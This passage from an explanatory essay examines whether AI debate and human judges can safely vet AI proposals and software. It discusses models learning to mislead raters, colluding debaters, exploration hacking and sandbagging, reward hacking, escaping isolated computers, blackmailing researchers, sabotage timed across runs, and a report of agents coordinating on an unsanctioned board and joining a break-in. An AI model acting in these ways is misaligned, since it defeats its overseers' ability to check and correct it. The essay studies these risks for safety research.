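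Someone also has to choose the test cases. A judge may perfectly predict what a proposal does on ordinary inputs and know nothing about the rare input that causes harm. The debater attacking the proposal could choose the cases, since it has a reason to look for ones the judge will get wrong. But it could also block a good proposal by choosing obscure cases that don't matter for safety, so the other debater would need a way to object.

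### How often an approved proposal is good

If good proposals are rare, most of the proposals a judge approves can be bad even when the judge is usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an AI system's proposals are good, and that the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 proposals, first at these rates and then with debate cutting the judge's approval rate for bad proposals from 5% to 0.1%.

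| | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Share of approvals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves 5% of bad proposals | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Judge approves 0.1% of bad proposals | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Judge approves 0.1%, but no good proposal exists | 0 | 10 | 0% |

If no proposal is both good and simple enough to understand, everything the judge approves is bad, and a longer search only makes it more likely that the judge will eventually approve something.

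Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula, for AI systems that produce many candidate answers and submit one that a checker accepts. Let p be the share of candidates that are good, τ the chance that the checker accepts a good one, and f the chance that it accepts a bad one. The chance of accepting any given candidate is

s = τp + f(1 − p)

and the chance of ending up with a good one after N candidates is

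(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are good, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance of accepting any candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore can't raise the chance of success above the 15% or 90% in the table.

The length of the search is still informative. On average, the judge would approve something after about 17 proposals in the first row of the table, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Suppose the judge approves 0.1% of bad proposals, but the developers think there is only a 50% chance that any good, simple proposal exists. If they search until the judge approves a proposal, it has a 45% chance of being good. If they stop after 100 attempts, a proposal approved by then has a 78% chance of being good, but they will find nothing about 37% of the time when good proposals do exist.

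In the discussion that produced the AES example, alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that approving a bad proposal is much worse than missing a good one, because developers can use more computing power to generate other proposals. For example, a stricter judge might approve only 9% of good proposals but just 0.01% of bad ones. About 90% of its approvals would still be good, as in the second row, but the search would take about 1,000 proposals instead of 100. If the judge still approved 0.1% of bad proposals, however, only 48% of its approvals would be good. Strictness therefore helps only if it reduces approvals of bad proposals by at least as large a proportion as approvals of good ones.

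Leike doubted that people could reach the necessary accuracy unaided, but was optimistic that they could with AI assistance. The fiftyfold improvement in the table is an assumption, and no debate experiment has shown an improvement close to that size on questions the judge could not already answer.

Majority voting helped Carro and colleagues' human judges, but it can also increase false acceptances because it reinforces whatever most judges already believe. A bad proposal that fools each judge 70% of the time will win a majority of three independent judges 78% of the time. Iyengar shows that voting makes approvals less trustworthy in a long search whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Voting among AI judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions. On the mathematics problems, a third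 of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

Good proposals may also become rarer over time. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, shows that if the false-positive rate stays fixed, invalid results can accumulate faster than new genuine ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar pattern in programming tasks. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that needed many were the hard ones, where a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. If false positives are harmful, the best number of attempts can be small. A developer using simplicity selection should expect the same pattern, because the jobs that require the longest search are the ones least likely to have a simple solution.

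### Searching for whatever the judge approves

These calculations treat the judge's error rates as fixed, but an AI system that receives feedback can learn what the judge tends to miss. If it learned enough to raise the false acceptance rate from 0.1% to 1%, the share of approved proposals that are good would fall from 90% to 48%.

Yudkowsky made the general argument in a discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. He imagined an AI that writes sentences and learns from a person's ratings of them. People can tell good arguments from bad ones when the arguments come from other people, because human judgment developed under the amount of pressure that people can apply. But the AI is useful only if it searches harder than a person would for sentences that earn high ratings. If it searches hard enough, he argued, it will find sentences that exploit unknown flaws in human judgment.

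He illustrated the problem with a statistical example that also applies to simplicity. Suppose how simple a proposal looks is the sum of how simple it is and the judge's error, and the last two each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. If a proposal looks 3 units simpler than average, then on average 1.5 of those units are real and 1.5 are error. If the error instead has a variance of 10, a proposal that looks 11 units simpler than average is, on average, only 1 unit simpler.

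Even then, the simplest-looking proposal is somewhat simpler than average. Selection works less well if the judge makes much larger errors about some kinds of proposals than others, because a wide search tends to find the kinds the judge is most wrong about. Early search engines had this problem. Counting how often a page used the word "omelet" was a good way to find recipes until spammers filled their pages with it.

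In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in small language models that are now well out of date. They trained the models on rewards that imitated human approval, then asked people to check the answers. When people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it. When they had ten minutes to check each answer to a programming problem, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models' accuracy barely improved on either task.

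Some of the programs became harder to read, which selecting for simplicity would discourage. But the models also learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the human checkers thought of, and selecting for simplicity would favor such a program if it were short and tidy. The checkers worked quickly and alone, so the experiment shows what happens without an opponent to point out the missing test.

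Ngo agreed with nearly all of Yudkowsky's argument about ratings, and considered it a reason to develop debate. He hoped debate would let people reliably judge more complex arguments. It would still fail beyond some level of complexity, but perhaps only after people had used it to find a better method. He also argued that to prevent extinction, judges only have to recognize catastrophes, which should be much easier than getting every subtle question right.

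Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well human reasoning holds up when someone is trying to win. Ngo cited Sperber and Mercier's psychological theory that people evolved to reason mainly to justify themselves and evaluate each other's arguments. Reasoning still works well enough to do science, so Ngo expected it to survive some bad incentives in debate. Yudkowsky replied that nobody gains by making a new kind of argument until listeners can already be persuaded by it, so the ability to recognize good arguments must have evolved for some other reason. Ngo clarified that he meant a contest in which speakers try to persuade and listeners try to tell better arguments from worse ones. Neither account shows how people would cope with arguments from something much more capable than any human speaker.

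Other participants disagreed about whether debate avoids the problem or only moves it. One pointed out that a judge who sees only isolated steps of a mathematical proof gives the system little to exploit, and hoped that debates could work the same way. Another replied that games such as Go have fixed rules, while a debate's rules are partly the judge's habits of mind. If those habits have weaknesses, the debaters will search for them. Someone would have to correct the weaknesses first, and that would be most of the work of making the AI safe.

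In the discussion that included Leike, one participant offered a counting argument. Of all the documents of a certain length, perhaps 2^200 describe a plan that looks promising to a human reviewer, and only 2^100 of those would work. A plan chosen at random from the promising ones would almost certainly fail. The obvious reply is that nobody chooses plans at random, and that the same reasoning would imply that plans written by people almost certainly fail too. A system trained to do good work is more likely to find plans that work. Another participant thought that fooling reviewers is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but that doing good work quickly becomes easier when the review is long and includes equally well-informed critics.

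Requiring simplicity reduces both the share of proposals that are good and the rate of false acceptances. It makes approvals more trustworthy only if false acceptances fall by the larger factor. In the illustrative example with 5% false acceptances, suppose that only 0.2% of simple proposals are good, instead of 1%. If simplicity makes flaws so visible that false acceptances fall to 0.5%, the share of approvals that are good rises from 15% to 27%. If false acceptances fall only to 2%, that share drops to 8%. Nobody has measured either factor for real proposals.

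### What the rule gives up

Christiano described what people lose by refusing proposals they don't understand in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Suppose an AI recommends a particular design for a particle accelerator, and its reasons involve physics that nobody can follow. People can build it and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, he said, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do."

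Leike's advice to generate more proposals does not help here. It works when the judge misses good proposals by accident, because the AI will produce another good one. If every good accelerator design depends on the unfamiliar physics, the judge will refuse them all, however many the AI offers.

People already rely on many things they can't fully explain. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of aircraft wings. Some of the scientists who model wings mathematically admit that they don't understand the models well enough to explain them, and manufacturers still test new designs in wind tunnels. A rule that people must understand how a wing produces lift, down to the turbulence, might have kept aircraft on the ground. Engineers ask instead whether they understand the evidence that the wing will hold. A similar standard for AI proposals would require a simple argument that the proposal is safe,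 but allow the proposal itself to be complicated. Far fewer good proposals would be lost, but the method would depend on debate or testing to produce that argument.

How much understanding to demand also depends on the harm a mistake could do. If a good proposal brings a benefit B, a bad one does harm H, and q is the chance that an approved proposal is good, adopting it is worthwhile on average when

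qB > (1 − q)H

With q at 90%, this holds as long as the harm is less than nine times the benefit. The harm from an accelerator that doesn't work is a lot of wasted money, and its builders might reasonably accept that risk. If the harm could be a thousand times the benefit, q would have to exceed 99.9%, and even the better judge in the illustrative example would be far too unreliable. In such cases, the benefit lost by refusing proposals that nobody understands is small compared with the risk avoided.

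Ngo argued that almost all the value of a major scientific advance lies in its high-level concepts, and that people could put those concepts into practice without a highly capable AI supervising the details. If so, selecting for simple proposals might sacrifice little even in ambitious work, because developers could reject an incomprehensible design and still ask the AI to explain the principle behind it. This would work for an idea like the ReLU, but not if the value lay in thousands of small adjustments with no common principle, as it may in a neural network with billions of parameters.

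Developers lose more by refusing a proposal when they have competitors. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that people can't take AI slowly because others aren't, and those who advance faster end up with more of the world's resources. He expected the first developers of powerful AI to face rivals with systems almost as good, so they could not be very selective about how they used their own. He thought many people would adopt AI as soon as it was practical even without competition, to get richer sooner, and guessed that the problem might then be about a third as large.

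A developer who refuses every proposal it can't understand may fall behind one who accepts them, and the less careful developer's choices will then matter more. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty in MIRI's essay when he says that building a weak, safe system doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by refusing such proposals only when nobody could reverse the decision, but for those decisions the rule protects people only if rivals follow it too.

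## Judging whether a piece of AI software is safe to run

The decision to start an AI system can be irreversible. A company can stop a faulty payroll program and correct the payments, but it may be unable to recall an AI system that has copied itself onto other people's computers. A judge therefore needs to be especially reliable on the claim "this software is safe to run," even though that claim is unusually hard to judge.

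### Why it is harder than reviewing a code change

Programmers decide every day whether a change to ordinary software is safe. Suppose someone changes 40 lines of an online shop's program so that it rounds prices differently. A colleague can compare the new lines with the old ones and write tests, because the shop has an exact rule for rounding. The shop can then try the new version on 1% of its customers and go back to the old one if something goes wrong.

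A new version of an AI model offers few of these advantages. Retraining can change billions of weights at once, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing by comparing the old weights with the new ones. Some of the software is ordinary code, such as the part that controls which files the model may open, and a debater can point to a faulty line there. But most of what the model does depends on the weights. A debater who thinks the weights are dangerous has to find an input that makes the model misbehave, or explain what some part of the network does.

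In a discussion with Yudkowsky published in 2022, Shah suggested that AI assistants could help people judge whether AI software is safe to run. An assistant might study a network's weights and give each part a name that people understand. It might even rewrite the whole network as a readable Python program. Assistants could also search for inputs that make the network do something people would rate as bad.

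Shah meant the Python program as a way to understand the network. If the program worked as well as the network and people could follow it, developers could also run it instead, which would be a form of simplicity selection. Yudkowsky had considered similar ideas and did not expect them to be enough. He argued that better tools might give people stronger evidence that their systems planned to kill them, but no way to build a system that didn't. Shah replied that developers could train the system on the bad inputs that the assistants found. Yudkowsky counted this among the clever training tricks that he expected to be inadequate.

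The proposition also covers every input the software might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 words, most of them nonsense. Developers can test only a tiny sample. If they try a million typical requests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below about 3 in a million. A system that handles a billion requests a day could still fail on 3,000 of them. Developers also learn little from these tests about unusual requests, such as those from someone trying to make the system misbehave.

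Finally, "safe" has no exact definition. The shop can write down its rounding rule in full, but nobody has a comparable rule for never causing serious harm. A developer might prove that a program never opens a certain file, but the program could do harm in many other ways.

### When testing is dangerous

The shop can learn from its 1% of customers because a wrong price does little damage. Yudkowsky described a case where this approach fails. Developers ask an AI to design a billion molecular machines, label the designs that wipe out humanity as bad, and train the AI on those labels. This can't work because the first design that wipes out humanity would also kill the people doing the labeling.

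Developers therefore have to train and test a system on tasks where it cannot do serious damage, and hope that its good behavior carries over to more dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected the system's abilities to carry over but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He pointed out that a robot which has only learned to drive blue cars will not necessarily drive red ones badly.

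Christiano was more optimistic about laboratory tests in a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system earns rewards by cheating, before it became catastrophic. A harder case is a system that behaves well only so that it can pursue other goals later. Christiano thought that if this problem arises at all, researchers have a better than even chance of studying it in advance.

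He also described an experiment that he thought would persuade AI companies to slow down. Researchers would train smarter and smarter versions of an AI in a setting where an overseer corrects it whenever it cheats, but a smart enough version could disable the overseer. If the AI behaved well until it was able to disable the overseer, then did so without any earlier failed attempts, this would show that a clean record can be misleading. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would hold in the real world, where a system might, for example, start keeping notes on the internet that its developers never examine.

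### Six conditions for a correct verdict

Since tests cannot cover the most dangerous situations, the judge needs an argument that connects the tests to those situations. Debate could provide one, but six conditions would have to hold:

1. The judge rules on the right question.
2. The debaters oppose each other and stay within the rules of the game.
3. If the software is dangerous, a debater can find the flaw.
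4. The judge can follow the argument about it.
5. At least one candidate is safe and has a simple enough argument for its safety.
6. The remaining errors are rare enough for the harm they could do.

The consequences depend on which of these conditions fails. If no safe candidate has a simple argument, an accurate judge will reject every candidate, and the developers will lose time and the software's value. If the debaters work together against the judge, the judge may confidently approve a dangerous system.

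### Asking the right question

Judging whether software is safe requires knowing what it will be able to do and who will use it. The same model might be safe for correcting spelling on a computer with no internet connection and unsafe for running a power station. Buhl and colleagues therefore build their argument around a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

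The judge also has to know what counts as the system. Alfour worried that a model might become part of a larger system that includes its tools, its notes and other models. Christiano agreed in principle that even a model with a pencil and paper could do kinds of thinking that the model alone could not. Such a combination could deliberately disempower people even if the model itself contained no representation of that aim. A debate about the weights alone might then correctly conclude that they contain no such plan, even though people would still be in danger.

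Christiano did not think this made the problem hopeless. If the model is trying to do what people want, it should also try to keep the larger system under control, and it may be better at this than people. But that is a prediction about the model's future competence, so a debate about safety would have to cover it too.

A question can also be too narrow. Suppose a judge asks whether a research paper written by an AI system contains any untrue claims. A paper that describes 50 safety tests a model passed but omits two it failed could pass this check. Buhl and colleagues would also ask whether the paper is informative about the original question, and would hold debates about what the system did while preparing the paper. They acknowledge that this may still miss a series of choices that each look harmless but together do damage.

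A broader question, such as "Will running this software be good for the world?", leaves out very little, but the answer depends partly on values, so evidence alone would not settle it. Buhl and colleagues' setting excludes questions that involve value judgments.

Christiano also preferred to ask the narrower question of whether an AI was using its abilities to deliberately disempower humanity, rather than whether it could accurately predict the results of a plan that might end the world, since no AI would have experience of such a plan. The narrower question is easier to judge because debaters can look for signs of a deliberate attempt without predicting everything that might happen. But an AI that caused a disaster by accident would still pass this test.

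One remedy would be to let the debater attacking the software win by identifying a serious danger that the question leaves out. The defender would then have to prepare for dangers that nobody had listed, which would make even safe software harder to approve.

The answer can also become outdated if the system keeps learning while people use it, as it would in Buhl and colleagues' proposal. The system may become more capable and need fewer steps to do harm. A verdict on the current version is therefore weak evidence about later versions, unless the argument also covers how the system will change.

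### Debaters who stop opposing each other

Because debate is zero-sum, no secret agreement can increase both debaters' rewards. They would have a reason to collude only if they cared about something else. For example, both might want a dangerous program to run. One would argue that it was safe, while the other raised a few weak objections and lost. To the judge, this would look like an ordinary debate about safe software.

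Using copies of one model for both sides makes the debaters equally strong, but it may also make collusion easier. The model's total reward is the same whichever copy wins, so it loses nothing overall if the attacking copy withholds strong objections. Training still rewards the attacking copy when a strong objection wins, but it can't reinforce such objections if the model never makes them.

A debater might avoid a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn about it. Buhl and colleagues call this kind of behavior exploration hacking. Developers would see the debater's performance level off, just as it would if the debater had run out of good arguments. They would therefore need evidence that the debater is not passing up large rewards, which the paper calls an exploration guarantee.

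One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she had already found the best strategies, but her reward would also hold steady if Bob were deliberately holding back. Developers could also take a model they already trust, generate many answers from it, pick the best, and measure how much better it is than a typical answer. This gives a rough minimum for how much a stronger model should be able to improve by exploring. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap in their argument.

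Debaters could also collude with the judge if the judge is a model trained to predict human verdicts. The judge does not need superhuman abilities, so Buhl and colleagues suggest using a model too weak to scheme and testing it for skills such as deception.

AI agents have already coordinated without permission outside debate. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Developers therefore can't assume that agents are isolated just because they intended them to be. The findings don't show that debaters would collude, because these agents were not competing in a zero-sum game.

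### What Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Collusion also came up when Shah and Yudkowsky discussed debate. Shah had proposed debate as a way for a person and an AI to supervise another AI. Training would start with easy questions, such as those about facts or mathematical theorems, and move on to ones such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea. Eventually, the debaters would argue about the next step in the kind of "pivotal" act Yudkowsky thinks people will need AI for.

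Yudkowsky asked what the final stage would look like, and whether the AI would tell people to email a DNA sequence to a certain address and then mix the proteins that arrived by FedEx in salt water. Shah said it might, but that people would judge the reasoning behind the instructions as well as the results of following them.

Shah worried that a smart AI might notice it was playing against itself and refuse to treat the game as zero-sum, though he was unsure whether this made sense. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that developers had prevented the two AIs from coordinating through logical decision theory. Under this theory, an agent takes into account that other agents who reason the same way will make the same choice, so copies could cooperate without exchanging messages. Even then, Yudkowsky said, each AI might tell people that the other's plan was murderous, and he asked what people should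 do in that case.

Shah answered that if training carried over perfectly to these harder questions, there should be a large tree of arguments that justified the right plan in terms people could understand. But the debaters might not be able to find the branch that matters even if such a tree exists, which is the problem with obfuscated arguments. The people in Yudkowsky's example could also reject both plans. This would be safe as long as they did not need to act, but it would let either debater block a good plan with a frightening accusation.

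Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach rather than pursue the two accusations, mainly because he did not believe that systems trained on text would learn to design important new things by writing out their reasoning. This objection is much weaker now that Claude has helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, although a mathematical proof is not a design for a machine.

Shah then asked what would go wrong if the system did learn to reason well and its training carried over perfectly. He concluded that, in Yudkowsky's view, this assumed the entire problem was already solved, and Yudkowsky emphatically agreed. So their main disagreement about debate was over what kind of system training would produce. They said little about whether a judge could follow a complex claim.

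Neither Shah nor Yudkowsky proposed rejecting complicated plans until a simpler one appeared. Shah did think it helped that a catastrophic plan would have to be complicated enough to fool the people carrying it out. But he came to understand Yudkowsky as saying that reading a superintelligence's plan adds no safety, because the system would choose a plan that convinced people and still served its own goals. If so, asking for a simple plan would not help either, since a system that can deceive people with a complicated plan might also be able to do it with a simple one. One could reply that a simple plan has fewer places to hide a harmful step, but nobody knows how much this would restrict a system much more capable than its judges.

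### Debaters who leave the game

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection in the comments on the discussion. He wrote that debaters who plan ahead to win will probably think of escaping from their isolated computer and hacking the judge or the opponent, while debaters who don't plan this way won't be capable enough to do anything pivotal.

He later withdrew the claim that these were the only two possibilities, because an AI could also try to win while following the spirit of the rules. But he still thought it more than 50% likely that straightforward debate training would produce an AI with destructive aims. He reasoned that training would make the AI value something connected with winning debates, but give it no direct reason to favor or oppose taking over the world. The AI would therefore want to take over if that would bring more of what it valued.

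Shah replied that people are very capable without pursuing their goals in such an extreme way, and that AI systems might be similar. He put the chance of catastrophe in his own scenario at perhaps 30%, but called the number very unstable and said 50% also seemed plausible.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI illustrated the disagreement with a televised debate about gun control that has a $1,000 prize. One debater gets angry and blurts out the first reply that comes to mind. Another thinks carefully about what will persuade the judge. A third realizes the broadcast is worth far more than the prize, and considers hijacking it to advertise a business or making a deal with the opponent. A fourth has lost interest in the debate and is collecting the sun's energy. Bensinger thought these debaters differed only in how many options they considered and how well they searched them.

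Shah accepted that such behavior lies on a continuum, but thought an AI might become more capable mainly by searching the same limited set of options more skillfully. Another commenter doubted that an AI whose efforts were as limited as a person's could do better safety research than any person, and nobody had evidence to settle the disagreement.

In a follow-up from February 2022, Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that learned its training goal perfectly could be dangerous. People make systematic mistakes when they rate things, so an AI that accurately learned what earns high ratings would learn that manipulating people or seizing control of the rating system earns them too. Debate gives the opponent a reason to expose manipulation within the debate, but the opponent cannot win by pointing out that the other debater has already seized control of the rating system.

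Developers therefore need protections outside the debate, such as isolated computers. The debaters are AI software too, so someone has to judge them safe to run before they can help judge anything else. Developers could restrict them to writing text, but Buhl and colleagues note that a system that can only talk to researchers might still persuade or blackmail them into giving it more access. Their safety case would need a separate argument about this risk.

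### Whether the opponent knows what the planner knows

Even a loyal opponent may not see the danger. Alfour described a supervising AI that can reliably evaluate the effects of plans up to a day ahead. The planner it supervises learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within that time. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that will cause a disaster later. The supervisor and the people relying on it see nothing wrong, so they approve the plan.

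Christiano asked how the planner could learn to look years ahead without the supervisor learning to do so too. In his simplest version, both are parts of the same neural network and learn from the same data. Training rewards the planner for proposing plans that people approve with the supervisor's help, and the supervisor for answering questions accurately. If the planner uses a calculator, for example, both see the result. Neither has to predict everything correctly, as long as the supervisor's answers are at least as accurate as the beliefs behind the planner's choices.

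This is a good reply to the version of the problem in which only the planner improves. But even with a shared network, the supervisor may not use what the network has learned. Christiano said that his research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands the consequences of a plan and the supervisor's answers do not reflect this. Sharing a network also cannot reveal a flaw that neither part of the network has detected, such as one in an obfuscated argument.

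### Arguments that no experiment can check

Once the opponent finds a flaw, the judge still has to recognize it, and how hard that is depends on the kind of evidence. In an essay on using AI to do safety research, Carlsmith distinguishes work that people can check with experiments or formal methods from work they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. A claim that a training method reduces cheating on a certain test is the first kind. Philosophy and long-range forecasts are mostly the second, and people have a much worse record of agreeing on them.

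A safety case for a powerful AI system needs both experimental evidence and an argument that combines it into an overall estimate of risk. Experiments can supply many of the facts, but none can confirm the overall estimate before the system runs. The judge therefore has to assess the kind of argument that people find hardest to settle.

Carlsmith doubts that debate can always make up for this. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if the work were split into small tasks and they could listen to AIs debate it. Human string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate an AI's string theory if it were far beyond their own.

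However, Carlsmith thinks developers can start with an easier task. An AI that does safety research as well as the best human experts would already be very useful, and people should find its work easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. It could also run many experiments to find out where debate fails. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this would help people learn to judge the more philosophical work.

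People can also judge work by how it was produced. Readers trust a colleague's report partly because they know the colleague was trying to get it right, and they usually have less evidence of this with an AI. An AI secretly pursuing its own goals could sabotage its research in ways designed to escape notice, so the judge would have to rely almost entirely on checking the work itself. Carlsmith would therefore be more willing to use a possibly deceptive AI for research that experiments can check than for research that rests on argument alone.

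Vague terms make such arguments even harder to judge. In one subclaim, "safe" might mean that the software passed its tests, and in another that it can't cause serious harm. Cross-examination can expose this change in meaning, but Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, does not. They hope future protocols can combine the strengths of both.

The judge also needs a candidate whose safety argument is simple enough to follow, and nobody can be sure in advance that one exists. If developers can't simplify the software itself, they can sometimes simplify the argument by limiting where the software runs and what it can affect. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues takes this approach.

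### A setting that can tolerate mistakes

In their example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for research on AI. One copy of the system advises the staff and cannot run code. Another works in a data center with no outside connection. The staff send it a question and let it use the computers there however it likes for about 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human work. It sends back a research paper, and the staff then reset the data center. The argument concerns this second copy and has four main claims:

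1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the system, because training continues.
4. Errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first two claims depend on debaters exploring honestly, a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and accurate judges. To support the third claim, the company would hold debates about the system's actions while it is in use and regularly retrain it on the results. A system that started to behave differently in real use would then face the same pressure to be honest as it did in training.

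The fourth claim holds only if it takes many bad actions to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if the system had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. They ask how many such actions the system would need to sabotage a paper, for example by faking data, without anyone noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that the system takes 1,000 actions in each run and its errors occur at random. The table shows the chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage.

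| Bad actions needed for sabotage | Error rate of 0.1% | Error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 99.7% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 54% |

An error rate of 0.1% is therefore excellent if sabotage takes ten bad actions and useless if it takes one. The calculation is also too optimistic about a deceptive system, whose errors would not be random. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions. If the system could concentrate them in the runs where they mattered most, it could sabotage 100 papers at ten bad actions each. Resetting the data center makes this harder because each run starts without any record of the others. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, or interfere with the reset.

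As a further check, a version of the model trained for the purpose debates the finished paper several times, and the staff use the paper only if it passes every time. If a bad paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But if it passes because of a bias that every judge shares, more debates will not help. Some good papers will also fail, since one with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 77% of the time.

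Buhl and colleagues also suggest a more general way to express the limit on harm. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss would be at most roughly proportional to

hk√T + hε′T

where h is the most harm that any single decision can do, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate after the initial training. The first term covers what the system loses while retraining corrects it. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss from this source shrinks over time. The second covers errors that retraining does not remove. Both are proportional to h, so the setting counts as low-stakes only if no single decision can do much harm.

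### One decision that cannot be undone

If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, h is as large as everything at stake, and the formula provides no reassurance. The third and fourth of the safety case's four claims then fail. The third fails because retraining corrects a system only after it has made a mistake, which is too late if nobody can undo the damage. The fourth fails because one error is enough to cause the catastrophe. The developers would need evidence that the system will behave well the first time it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, even if it has been faking good behavior in training to avoid being changed.

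Judges' errors also matter more when they decide whether a piece of software is safe to run than they do in training. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds of training, so Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic ones. But in a single decision, a random mistake can be just as harmful as a systematic one.

It would also be very hard to show that a judge was accurate enough. To be 95% confident that a judge wrongly approves fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous systems, developers would need the judge to reject about 300,000 dangerous test cases without a mistake. They would have to build these cases artificially, and a judge who recognized artificial dangers might miss a real one. The judges in the debate experiments were far less accurate than this standard requires.

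Buhl and colleagues have two ideas for extending their argument to such decisions, though they are far from confident in either. One is to have the system generate many possible actions and debate them before it takes any, so that corrections come before the harm. They think this might make the third claim hold, but only part of the fourth. The other is to create tests that closely resemble real use, using methods developed to detect exploration hacking. They also think it plausible that people make fewer errors when an error would be more serious, so that most of the remaining errors would be minor.

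They do not think that current techniques make even the low-stakes argument strong. But they see a use for the argument if researchers can fill its gaps, because an early, carefully isolated system might do much of the safety research needed for later, more dangerous ones. This plan depends on how people use the research, since a flawed paper can do little damage while it remains in the company's files but could do a great deal if developers relied on it to decide that the next system was safe to run.
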